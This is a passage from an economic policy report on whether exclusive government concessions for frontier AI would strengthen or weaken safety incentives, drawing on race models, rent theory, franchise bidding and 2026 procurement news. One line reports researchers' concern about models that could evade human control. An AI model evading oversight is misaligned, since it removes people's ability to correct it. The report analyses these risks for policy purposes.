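# Exclusive state concessions for advanced AI and their effect on safety incentives

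## What an exclusive AI concession is and why a state might grant one

A concession is a right that a state grants by contract, for a limited time, to provide a service and earn the income from it. Governments have long used concessions for toll roads, ports, water networks and telephone systems. If a concession is exclusive, only the company that receives it, called the holder, may provide the service in a given area during the term. An exclusive AI concession would cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One company would get a country's frontier AI business, and in return it would accept safety obligations that it might otherwise refuse. It is hard to say whether this bargain would increase or reduce the government's power over safety, because economic theory gives good reasons for both answers.

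In a hypothetical case, a country grants one company a ten-year exclusive right to supply frontier AI to its public services and regulated industries, such as banks, hospitals and power companies. The company spends 1,000 million a year serving this market, including 100 million on safety work: testing models before release, watching for misuse, guarding the systems against theft and paying for outside inspection. Households and unregulated businesses can still buy AI from anyone.

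### Four arrangements that look similar

An exclusive concession goes to only one company, whereas an ordinary licence is open to every company that meets the standard. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists licensing among the ways a government could enforce safety rules on AI developers. Any number of companies might qualify for a licence, including none, and the government could revoke one company's licence while the others kept serving their customers.

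In a procurement contract, the government is a customer that remains free to buy similar things elsewhere. In October 2026, as EconoTimes reported in *Denmark Awards Nine Contract for Shared Public-Sector AI Assistant* (2026), Denmark's Agency for Digital Government chose Nine to help build shared systems for AI assistants on public websites. The contract did not give Nine an exclusive right to serve the Danish market. The invented case has elements of both procurement and a concession. Public services are among the holder's customers, but the banks and hospitals pay the holder directly, and the holder bears the risk that they will buy less than it hoped.

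Some people propose a state-owned project for the most advanced AI. The government would own the models and employ the staff, so it could give orders, but it could not influence the project by threatening private profits.

Companies also sign exclusive deals with each other. An agreement with Microsoft limited OpenAI's freedom to sell through other cloud providers. According to a news item carried by LexisNexis, OpenAI updated the agreement after its autumn 2025 restructuring so that it could work with rival clouds to reach national security customers. Such a deal binds only the two firms. Other companies keep their right to sell, and neither party takes on any duty to the public.

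### Why a company left alone spends too little on safety

An unsafe AI system imposes some costs on the company that made it, through lawsuits, repairs and lost customers, and others on people who never bought anything from the company. Economists call the second kind external costs, or negative externalities, and a company has no commercial reason to count them.

Suppose that spending another 10 million a year on testing would prevent accidents that cost 50 million a year on average. If the concession holder would bear 5 million of that cost and patients, bank customers and other people would bear the remaining 45 million, the holder will skip the tests because they cost it more than they save it, even though they would save the country as a whole a net 40 million a year.

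A very large share of the harm from frontier AI could fall on people outside the company that develops it. Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, were concerned about models that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, carry out ruinous cyberattacks or evade human control. They also warned that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is widely used, and that models spread quickly. They called self-regulation an important first step but thought it unlikely to be enough.

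So a government that cares about the other 45 million has to push. Safety leverage is the state's ability to make a company spend more on safety, or accept more delay, than it would without state pressure. If the concession holder would spend 60 million on its own and the government can get it to spend 100 million, the leverage is worth 40 million. If the holder would spend 100 million anyway, the country is just as safe, but the government has shown no leverage. An exclusive right could change what the holder would spend on its own or what the government can get it to spend. These effects are easy to confuse because a company that already spends heavily on safety can make the government seem to have more leverage than it does.

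The definition should include delay because delay can cost more than the tests. A concession holder with costs of 1,000 million a year needs to take in about 83 million a month to break even. If a safety review stopped all its sales for one month, the loss would nearly equal its annual safety budget. The loss is usually smaller because the company keeps selling its older model during the review.

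### Is one supplier cheaper?

Aside from any safety concerns, a government might want a single supplier because the market is a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it at lower total cost than two or more could. Formally, costs are subadditive, which means that if C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, then C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2) for any split of Q into Q1 and Q2 between two firms.

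When fixed costs are high and running costs are low, one company can serve the whole market for less than two could. If the concession holder spends 1,000 million, 800 million of that might stay the same however many hospitals use the service, while 200 million rises with use. Two companies with half the market each would spend 900 million apiece, or 1,800 million in total, to provide the same service. If safety work is a fixed cost, the country also pays for it twice with two companies, though a second team of testers may catch things the first one missed.

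Vipra and Korinek applied this reasoning to AI in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023). Training a leading model costs a great deal and answering one more question costs very little, so the average cost falls as use grows. The first company to enter the market has a further advantage, and talent, data and computing power are all scarce. Vipra and Korinek therefore expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, with strong competition among less capable models. The law professor Tejas Narechania had already made a similar claim about machine learning in general in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022). In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Narechania and Sitaraman found that three firms dominated cloud computing, and cited estimates that Nvidia had between 80 and 95 percent of the market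 for AI chips.

Vipra and Korinek advised regulators to keep the top of the market open to challengers and to hold whoever led it to utility-style standards on price, access and safety. Narechania and Sitaraman favoured rules on interoperability and equal access, along with publicly provided alternatives. None of them wanted the state to pick a winner. An exclusive concession starts from the same diagnosis but legally bars challengers, which is close to the opposite remedy.

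*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) disputes the claim that AI is a natural monopoly. It accepts that training the world's best model is enormously expensive, but argues that training one just as good six months later is cheap, because each gain in capability takes a disproportionate increase in computing power and because algorithms keep getting more efficient. Its example is the Chinese model DeepSeek v3, which followed OpenAI's GPT-4o. A company that spends heavily to lead therefore gets only a short lead before free or low-priced models match its abilities.

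Goldstein and Salib also reject the idea that the leading developer stays ahead because its users supply it with data. Since late 2024, they argue, progress has come mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems in virtual environments and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The results depend on the quality of the environments, which a large user base does little to improve. They add that the earlier papers predate both this change and the DeepSeek release, which seems a fair criticism. If market power does appear in AI, they advise doing nothing about it for now, because the hope of some monopoly profit encourages innovation.

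The fast-following part of the argument has held up. Nolan (2026) wrote in the August 2026 Fortune article *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that open-weight models (ones whose files anyone can download) from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were still landing "uncomfortably close" to the American frontier. Whether close is good enough for a government depends on the job. A model six months behind the best is probably fine for a tax office, but it may not be for people defending a power grid against attackers who have the newer one.

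The cost argument has a gap that neither side addresses, because neither is writing about concessions. Companies train frontier models for the world market. If one small country gives a single company exclusive rights to supply its public sector, the others will train their models anyway, and the world saves nothing on training. The country can save only on the costs of serving it in particular: security clearances, local data centres, links to old government databases and inspectors' time. These costs are far smaller than a training budget, so they make a much weaker case for excluding rivals.

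### What governments had signed by December 2026

None of the arrangements described here is exclusive. They come from the United States and South Korea, and even with the Danish contract they are a small sample. AI companies also have agreements with other governments, and governments do not always publish the terms, so an exclusive clause could exist somewhere. But when officials publicly discuss the number of suppliers, they say they want more.

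The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for US federal agencies, runs a programme called OneGov in which a company offers the same deal across the government. GSA (2025) announced that Anthropic would supply its Claude models to all three branches of government for $1, and a few weeks later GSA (2025) added xAI's Grok at $0.42 per organisation. OpenAI and Google had deals as well. By charging such nominal prices, the companies seem to be competing to get a very large customer used to their products, and a customer can come to depend on a supplier this way without granting it any exclusive right.

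OpenAI's deal with GSA came up for replacement in September 2026. The new one runs for 27 months, to the end of 2028, with no licence fee, half-price usage and no minimum commitment, according to *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026). About 23 million public employees at every level of government can use it. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) quotes a senior GSA official who invited more AI companies to join so that the agency could "expand choice, increase competition". The deal also includes GSA's own AI terms on protecting government data, so a buyer can evidently attach some conditions without granting a monopoly. In December, California took up the offer for its state and local agencies, again with no minimum number of users, according to *OpenAI Strikes Statewide Deal to Give California's Public Servants Access to AI* (Newsroom America,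 2026).

The Pentagon has come closest to having a sole AI supplier, though without granting an exclusive right. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had been the only large commercial AI maker whose models the Pentagon had approved for use, until the two had a dispute in early 2026. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, not including Anthropic, to run AI on its classified networks. It promised an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock", which means being unable to leave a supplier.

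Safety review in the United States has developed separately from government procurement. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in letting a centre at the Commerce Department test their models before release (Claims Journal, *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models*, 2026). On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted, based on their hacking abilities. The order states explicitly that none of this authorises compulsory licensing.

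The leading companies agreed to the framework at the White House in early August. Nolan's sources said that companies should hand over models that are nearly ready to launch, that open-weight models appeared to fall outside the scheme, and that a company's own staff might have only limited use of a model during the review. Smaller developers feared losing customers to the big firms' "government-approved" products, but they could do little to check whether this was likely because the administration kept the document private. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, according to Conner in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

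On paper, the framework is looser than a licence, but critics on both left and right call it a licence in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, another article by Conner, published by the Center for American Progress, bases this claim on the events of June. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the company had to withdraw them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the government cleared a broad launch in July. The Center openly opposes the administration, and its reading of OpenAI's motives is inference, but the sequence of events is clear. It bears directly on the value of a concession, because the government got two leading developers to accept delay without promising anyone exclusivity. It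 helped that the public had other suppliers while Anthropic's models were off the market.

South Korea has come closest to holding a competition for a national AI service. Stan reported in *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* (2026) that the science ministry opened bidding on 13 July for a free chatbot and a public-service agent for every resident. The programme runs through 2030, and at least half of the AI must come from domestic models. Six groups applied. Nam reported in *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public* (2026) that the ministry chose three, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao. The winners share 512 advanced Nvidia chips this year and get help with their costs from 2027. Like a concession, the programme has a limited term and was awarded by competition, but Han and Shin, reporting on its launch briefing, described the three winners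 as rivals who would start service together and compete for users.

Naver, which runs the country's largest mobile platform, decided not to bid. Nam reported that Naver worried about the timetable and about having to use other companies' models, and saw little return for the investment. A state that plans to attach strict safety terms to a grant faces a similar risk, because a strong company with a good business elsewhere can decline, leaving the state to choose among the remaining bidders.

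### Two answers

Some people think exclusivity strengthens the state, beginning when it awards the concession. Several companies want the same right, so the government can ask for safety commitments in return. After the award, the holder risks losing the profit above what it needs to stay in business, which economists call rent. Suppose the right earns the holder 50 million a year in rent and has five years to run. Withdrawal would cost it 250 million. Skipping one year of the extra tests, which would save 10 million, would then be profitable only if it raised the chance of losing the right by less than 4 percentage points. A company in a fiercely competitive market earns little rent, so it loses little if the government expels it.

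Exclusivity might also slow the release of new AI systems. Vipra and Korinek noted that competitive pressure can push companies to release products sooner and spend less on safety research, and that companies in a more concentrated market might take better account of the risks they create. A concession holder that cannot lose customers to a faster rival can wait another month before a release. The government also has only one company to inspect, so its few experts can learn that company's systems more thoroughly than they could learn those of five suppliers.

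Those who think exclusivity weakens the state point to the later years of a concession. By then hospitals have rebuilt their records around the holder's models, banks have retrained their staff, and the government needs the holder at least as much as the holder needs the government. Inspectors also have no second supplier whose practice could disprove the holder's claims that a certain test is impossible or that 100 million is the most anyone could usefully spend. Vipra and Korinek warned that regulators of a concentrated industry may come to serve it, and that a single model used everywhere can fail everywhere at once.

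Changing the rules also becomes expensive. Knowledge about AI safety advances quickly, and a test nobody had thought of in year one may look essential by year four. A government can impose a new requirement on a whole market by passing a law. But if it has sold an exclusive right on stated terms, the holder can ask for compensation or easier terms elsewhere in the contract.

The first account mostly describes the period before the contract has made the government dependent on the holder, and the second describes the period after. Which one applies depends on whether the government could really take the right away, because the 250 million of future rent restrains the holder only if it could be lost. If the hospitals cannot run for a month without the service and no other company is ready to step in, the chance of losing the right is close to zero whatever the holder does, so it can skip the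 tests and keep the 10 million.

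## Whether a firm without rivals takes more care

The strongest argument for an exclusive concession is that a holder with no local rivals can take its time over safety tests without losing customers. If so, the holder would take more care even if the government gained no leverage over it.

### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model the argument mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, uniformly distributed between 0 and a maximum μ. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions lower its score, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

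A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, sets how much skill counts compared with cutting corners. When μ is large, differences in capability outweigh anything a team could gain by skimping on safety.

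Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All n teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. Against this, its AI is now more likely to fail in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the cost are equal:

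s = μ / (e × n), or s = 1 if μ is at least e × n.

With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose s = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose s = 0.2, and the risk is 80 percent.

Information changes the result. A team that knows only its own capability gambles if it is weak and takes more care if it is strong. If everyone knows everything, the leader needs only to stay ahead of the runner-up, so its safety level is its lead divided by e. The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster when μ = 1:

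| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In this model, more enmity between teams raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. The risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Adding teams makes the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3.0 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks with safety and a weak team seldom beats four others.

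### The team that races alone

A lone team wins with any score, so its expected payoff is s × 1 + (1 − s) × 0 = s, and it does best by choosing complete safety. The formulas above don't give this result because they all assume at least two teams. Putting n = 1 into the first one gives s = μ/e, so a lone team with μ = 0.5 and e = 1 would take only half the possible precautions, but that formula includes a gain from beating rivals who do not exist.

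The apparently strong result for exclusivity depends on two simplifications. First, precautions in the model slow a team down but cost no money. Second, a disaster is the worst possible outcome for the team that causes it, whereas a real company may bear only a small part of the harm.

Both assumptions are easy to relax. If complete safety costs the lone team k, and a disaster leaves it with a payoff of d instead of 0 because other people bear most of the damage, its expected payoff becomes d + s(1 − d − k). It now takes every precaution if k is less than 1 − d, and none at all if k is more. An exclusive right therefore removes the holder's reason to hurry, but the holder may still skip precautions to save money. In the ten-year concession imagined earlier, the extra tests cost the holder 10 million a year and save it only 5 million, so it skips them whether or not it has rivals.

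### Rivals outside the concession

The n in the race model counts companies developing AI. A concession limits which companies may sell it in one place. If five developers are racing and a small country gives one of them its hospitals and banks, five developers are still racing. The holder can take its time over local decisions, such as when to move the hospitals to a new model, but its customers in other countries can leave if its next model is late.

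A large country could do more. If the United States let only one company build frontier models, its main remaining rivals would be Chinese, and Chinese open-weight models were close behind the American frontier in August 2026. The race might then have fewer developers who are more hostile to each other. In the version of the race model where nobody knows anyone's capability, the risk depends on hostility (e) multiplied by the number of developers (n). This product is 2 for both five mildly hostile developers (e = 0.4) and two bitterly hostile ones (e = 1), so at μ = 1 the risk is 50 percent in each case.

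Some people want to go much further than a concession and merge all Western development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) into one project. AGI roughly means AI that can do nearly all the economically useful work people do. The research organisation Forethought examined this idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and expected a merger to reduce racing among Western companies. The reduction might be small, because teams inside one project can race each other and regulation could calm a race between several companies. Forethought also pointed out that competition has benefits. Rivals scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and may sell safer products if customers can tell the difference, all of which a sole supplier has less reason to do.

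Forethought was unsure how centralisation would affect the race with China. Pooling American computing power might produce a bigger lead, and a country with a bigger lead can slow down at the dangerous moment without falling behind. The leader's safety level likewise rises in proportion to its lead in the race model. But China might pool its resources too, and a government that had centralised to beat China could find it politically hard to pause.

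Having a single project could also either help or harm security. It would have fewer systems to defend and could get government-grade protection, but foreign spies would try harder, and probably earlier, to break in. Forethought expected the project's files to be harder to steal but was not sure that theft would be less likely.

Forethought's best guess, with a lot of uncertainty, was that centralising AI development would do more harm than good, and the deciding reason was concentration of power. A single project would have no equally expert outsider to expose its malpractice, could keep its best systems to itself, and would work so closely with the government that a coup would become easier. Forethought also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended) below 10 percent. Someone who puts that risk much higher could accept most of this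 reasoning and still want a single project.

A concession would concentrate power less than this. The losing companies would keep their staff and models, so they could still contradict the holder in public. But a holder working inside ministries and hospitals would have much the same closeness to government that worried Forethought.

Another Forethought note, *An international project to develop AGI*, tentatively favours a project shared between democracies and modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental body set up to run communications satellites. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project, the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, and a contracted company would do the development. The plan is attractive because a temporary monopoly would give the project time to slow down, and even a pause of a few months could be very valuable. Its author worried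 about bureaucracy and concentrated power, and became more hesitant after writing the first version, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to solve alignment. This plan would stop rivals from developing AI at all, whereas a concession would only keep them out of one market.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, ranked an alliance led by the United States as the safest kind of project, followed by a single government and then private companies. Companies came last because market pressure and limited cash push them to release quickly, and because they do not have to account for harm to others. But Belfield thought a national project more likely than a private one to provoke other countries into racing. These rankings are one researcher's judgement rather than measurements.

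A project without domestic rivals might not be patient either. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) expected that a project run by the US government would probably still try to reach AGI before the country's adversaries. She therefore recommended written risk thresholds that force a halt and a board with legal power to block the training of a new model. If a government project needs such rules, a private concession holder with shareholders presumably does too.

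### What happened at the leading companies in 2026

The events of 2026 give some support to the idea that competition makes companies less cautious. In February, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. In November, critics cited that decision in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, which called the company unsafe. A company that keeps a promise to pause alone falls behind competitors that never made one. The decision does not prove that competition was the motive, but it is what one would expect from the model.

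In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. Competitors who ask for a slowdown together seem to think slowing down alone would hurt them too much. They could also have a less admirable motive, since a slowdown that binds everyone protects whoever is ahead.

Then, at the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident had forced the delay, and Anthropic had strong rivals at the time, so competition does not rule out caution. A company near the front can use part of its lead for safety, as the leader does in the race model. But six weeks is a short delay, and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued. None of these episodes shows what the same company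 would have done without rivals, which a government considering a concession would need to know.

### The profit a careless holder could lose

The other argument for exclusivity, that a holder will behave well to protect its rent, does not depend on racing.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the threat of losing customers is enough to keep a firm honest. In their model, a firm promises high quality, customers cannot check quality before they buy, and no court will enforce the promise. If the firm cheats, all its customers find out and never pay it for high quality again. The firm still cheats if competition has driven its price down to cost, because it has no future profit to lose. It stays honest only if the present value of its future profits from honest trading exceeds the one-time gain from cheating. At an interest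 rate of 5 percent, a year of cheating would have to earn more than 21 times as much as a year of honest trading to be worthwhile.

A firm also has more to lose if it has spent money it cannot recover elsewhere. A concession holder's local data centre could work as a pledge in this way if the holder could not easily sell or repurpose it.

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, calculated how large the rent has to be. If customers always notice a drop in quality by their next purchase, the yearly premium must equal the interest rate times the amount the firm would save by cheating. If they notice only some of the time, the premium must be larger. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of something buyers may fail to judge even after buying the product.

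For a concession, let g be the yearly saving from neglecting safety, R the yearly rent, r the discount rate (how much less next year's money is worth than this year's), and p the chance that neglect will cost the holder its right. A permanent rent of R a year is worth R/r today. The holder keeps up its safety work only if

g ≤ p × R/r, which means that R must be at least r × g/p.

Suppose the holder could save its entire safety budget of 100 million a year and r is 0.1. If neglect carries a 50 percent chance of losing the right, a rent of 20 million a year is enough to keep the holder careful. If the chance is only 5 percent, the rent must be 200 million a year, a fifth of the holder's total costs of 1,000 million.

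Real concessions end, so the rent at stake shrinks every year. The yearly rent needed to protect the same 100 million, in millions, is:

| Years of rent still to come | p = 0.5 | p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| No end date | 20 | 200 |
| 10 | 33 | 325 |
| 5 | 53 | 528 |
| 1 | 220 | 2,200 |

In the final year of the concession, no future rent remains, so the condition fails for any value of R unless the holder hopes to win the next concession or cares about its reputation in other markets.

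The chance p is the chance that somebody notices the neglect multiplied by the chance that the government then acts on it. If inspectors catch half of all neglect and the government would withdraw the right in one detected case out of ten, p is only 0.05. Better inspection and a credible threat can therefore reduce the rent needed. Raising p from 0.05 to 0.5 would cut that rent by 180 million a year in the case with no end date, so even heavy spending on inspectors could be cheaper than paying the holder more. Here the banks and hospitals would pay the rent.

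Exclusivity raises R, but it also leaves fewer people able to punish the concession holder. In Klein and Leffler's account, customers punish a firm by buying elsewhere. A hospital in an exclusive territory cannot buy frontier AI from another firm, so the threat of punishment must come entirely from the government.

### Evidence from banks, reactors and airlines

Banking has produced the most research on this question. A bank's charter, its licence to operate, is worth more when the law limits competition. *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) argues that growing competition had reduced the value of American bank charters and that banks had responded by taking more risk and holding less capital. Deposit insurance encouraged this because banks paid the same rate for it however much risk they took, so other people covered much of the loss. Keeley tested the idea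 in a 1988 working paper on 85 large bank holding companies between 1970 and 1986. The setting resembles the AI case because both involve a valuable licence and harm to outsiders.

Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, reviewed studies of bank competition and risk and called the evidence "mixed". They also argued that concentration can make banks riskier, because a bank with few competitors charges more for loans, and borrowers who owe more interest take bigger risks to pay it.

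Boyd, De Nicolò and Al Jalal (2006), in *Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, examined two samples: about 2,500 American banks in 2003, and between 13,000 and 18,000 yearly observations of banks in 134 non-industrialised countries from 1993 to 2004. In both, banks in more concentrated markets earned higher profits and were more likely to fail. This counts against the rent argument, the argument that firms take more care when they have more profit to lose.

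Researchers still disagree about whether competition makes banks less stable. Havránek and Žigraiová, in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, collected 598 estimates from 31 studies and found that the results depended systematically on how researchers defined competition and stability. The banking evidence therefore gives a government no firm reason to expect that protected profits alone will make a company careful.

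The mechanism Boyd and de Nicoló described may have a counterpart in AI. If the holder of an exclusive concession charges hospitals a high price, some of them will buy less of the approved service, and their staff may paste patients' records into whatever chatbot they use at home. The country's use of AI could then become less safe even if the holder's own system were very safe.

Nuclear power is closer to AI in the kind of accident people fear. From the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's reactors or moved them into separate companies, and these reactors went from earning regulated prices to selling power in competitive markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (Hausman 2013) compared these reactors with the rest, before and after the change. Unplanned power changes fell by 17 percent,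 fires by 46 percent and serious enforcement actions by 35 percent. Such events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise, but they ruled out even moderate increases. The fall in unplanned power changes is the weakest result. It becomes much smaller after correcting problems in the data and method, and it is indistinguishable from zero in data from before 2008.

Hausman (2014) thought the explanation was the profit an owner lost when a safety problem closed a reactor. Nuclear plants cost much less to run than the fossil-fuel plants that set the market price, so closures were expensive. Regulated utilities lost less from a closure because they could pass more of their costs on to customers. The result fits the rent condition but doesn't support exclusivity, because the rents came from a competitive market. It also suggests that a government should avoid a concession that simply reimburses the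 holder's costs, since the holder would then lose little when its service stopped.

Hausman added several cautions. Nobody can directly measure the risk of a meltdown, only smaller events that are probably correlated with it. Owners do not pay the full cost of a catastrophe, so they need strict regulation anyway. The incentive also depends on a regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. It may fade at plants that are about to close, which is the last-year problem.

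Nancy Rose, an economist, followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and reported in 1990 that the less profitable ones tended to have more accidents and near misses, especially among the smaller carriers. Profitable airlines may have been taking more care in order to protect their future earnings. It could equally be that struggling airlines could not afford maintenance, in which case a government could get the same benefit by making sure that no supplier was close to bankruptcy.

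### The race to win the right

Even if rent does make the holder of a concession careful, companies will first compete to win the concession. The race model describes this contest quite well, and a larger future profit makes the prize larger. A company that loses a hospital's business in an open market can try again next year, but one that loses an exclusive concession is shut out for the whole term, which in the model means a higher e. With five bidders who know nothing about each other's capability and μ = 1, increasing e from 0.5 to 1 raises the risk of disaster from 60 to 80 percent. These numbers come from a toy model and are not forecasts, but the direction is plausible, because bidders would have good reason to rush out an impressive system in time for the selection.

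A government could weaken this effect by giving bidders points for safety, if its officials can tell which bidders have earned them. It could also allow more time, since a tight timetable can deter strong bidders, as one helped to deter Naver in South Korea.

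## How the right is awarded and what bidders promise

A government that wants only one supplier can avoid paying a monopolist's price by making companies compete for the right to be that supplier. Economists call this franchise bidding. It works well for some services, but the competition that lowers the price also favors companies that promise safety work they don't intend to do.

### Competition for the field

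In 1859 the English reformer Edwin Chadwick proposed replacing competition "within the field" with competition "for the field", in which companies would bid to run a whole service for a set period. *Chadwick and Demsetz on Competition and Regulation* (Crain and Ekelund, 1976) recounts his objection to London's water supply, where rival companies had laid two or three sets of pipes under many of the same streets and still delivered poor water. Paris had merged its gas companies on roughly the lines he proposed. By Chadwick's account, private customers then paid 30 percent less, public customers paid 40 percent less, and the shareholders' property rose 24 percent in value.

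Chadwick also applied the idea to trades that were not natural monopolies, such as funerals. London had more than 600 undertakers for about 120 funerals a day, but bereaved families had no time to compare them, so competition did little to hold prices down. Paris put its funerals out to tender, and Chadwick calculated that London's annual bill of £626,000 would have been £166,000 at Parisian rates. Hospitals buying AI have a similar problem if they can't tell which supplier is safe.

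Harold Demsetz, an American economist, revived the idea in 1968 and argued that competitive bidding could make the regulation of utilities unnecessary. MIT's *Franchise Bidding and CATV*, a set of lecture notes, describes the simplest version, in which an auctioneer names a price for the service and keeps lowering it until only one company is still willing to provide it. Suppose running the ten-year AI concession would cost three companies 1,000 million, 1,030 million and 1,080 million a year. The last rival drops out at 1,030 million, so the cheapest company wins at about that price and makes a profit of about 30 million a year. The public ends up with one supplier, at a price that depends on its closest rival's costs.

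The economist Lester Telser objected that this price would still cover average cost, which is well above the cost of serving one more customer, so people would buy too little. In the example, 800 million of the 1,000 million is fixed, so the average price would be five times the running cost. One answer is a two-part price, with a fixed fee for joining and a low charge for use. That would also give hospital staff less reason to use unapproved chatbots.

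The legal scholar Richard Posner took up the question for cable television, where American cities were awarding local franchises. In *Cable Television* (Posner, 1970), he discussed what a city could demand, such as reasonable fees, a ceiling on profits or a suitable range of services, and urged cities to experiment. In *The Appropriate Scope of Regulation in the Cable Television Industry* (Posner, 1972), he concluded that only limited regulation could be justified. Chadwick had been less trusting, and his plan needed able officials to run the contest, study the costs and enforce the contract. Crain and Ekelund think he was right that bidding changes the regulator's job but doesn't eliminate it.

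Demsetz's argument requires many potential bidders who would find it too costly to collude, and a fairly simple product. Joskow (2007), in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, thinks bidding suits rubbish collection and ambulances, because the service is easy to describe and the vehicles can move to another town when the contract ends. Bidding works much less well when suppliers must sink money into long-lived local assets, or when technology and quality keep changing. An AI developer can sell the same model elsewhere, but the technology and quality of frontier AI change far more than those of rubbish collection.

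Competitive bidding can work even when the contract is complex. London Underground put a thirty-year contract for its electricity network out to tender and, according to *Competitive Bidding for a Long-term Electricity Distribution Contract*, avoided the problems that had made Oakland's cable franchise the standard example of failure. The contract took considerable resources to write and monitor, and both sides expected to modify it repeatedly.

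### What companies can bid

*Granting and Renegotiating* (Guasch 2004), a study of Latin American infrastructure concessions, lists the criteria governments have used to choose among bidders. The most common for water and toll roads is the lowest price to users. Guasch dislikes this criterion because governments review prices every few years anyway, and because a winner that has paid nothing for the right can threaten to walk away. It is also bad for safety, because companies can bid lower by spending less on safety, and strong competition removes the rent that was supposed to make the holder careful.

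Alternatively, the state can fix the price to users and give the right to whoever pays most for it. Suppose the fixed prices bring in 1,050 million a year and costs are 1,000 million. Ignoring discounting, the margin over ten years is worth 500 million, and strong competition would push the payment towards that sum, leaving the winner with almost no profit over the whole term. But once the winner has paid, losing the right would lose it 50 million a year, so the payment works like a deposit. A yearly fee would not have this effect, because the holder would stop paying when it lost the right.

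Guasch recommends collecting the money at the start and holding it in a trust that pays the government each year, so that later governments also benefit. Concessions awarded for the lowest price were renegotiated more than five times as often as those awarded for the highest payment. For AI, awarding the right for the highest payment has two drawbacks. The banks and hospitals would pay the extra 50 million a year, and a careless company could still outbid a careful one. A company that plans to save 40 million a year on safety can offer 400 million more for the right. Like any rent, the deposit deters neglect only if the holder expects to lose it for being negligent.

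Governments also ask bidders to promise investment, and an AI company could promise to spend 100 million a year on safety. Guasch warns that the two sides then argue about what counts as investment. At Peru's El Callao airport, the concession holder claimed about $60 million and the regulator accepted $27 million. An AI company and its regulator could have the same argument over engineers who split their time evenly between safety and making the product more reliable. Guasch would rather specify results, which is easy for a new water treatment plant but hard when the desired result is that accidents don't happen.

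A rarer design awards the right to the company that asks for the smallest total revenue, in present value, and ends the concession when the company has collected that sum. If a safety review stopped sales for a month, the holder would get extra time at the end to earn the money back. This would help an AI company less than a road company, which spends most of its money on construction, because the AI company would have to keep paying for staff and computing power during the extra time. Guasch also thinks the design is unsuitable where the quality of the holder's service strongly affects demand.

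### How a low bid can pay for itself

Suppose an honest bidder asks for 1,000 million a year, which just covers its costs, including 100 million of safety work. A rival with the same costs thinks it has a 60 percent chance of persuading the government to raise the price to 1,100 million from the third year. If it bids b, its expected income over ten years is

2b + 8 × (0.6 × 1,100 + 0.4 × b) = 5.2b + 5,280.

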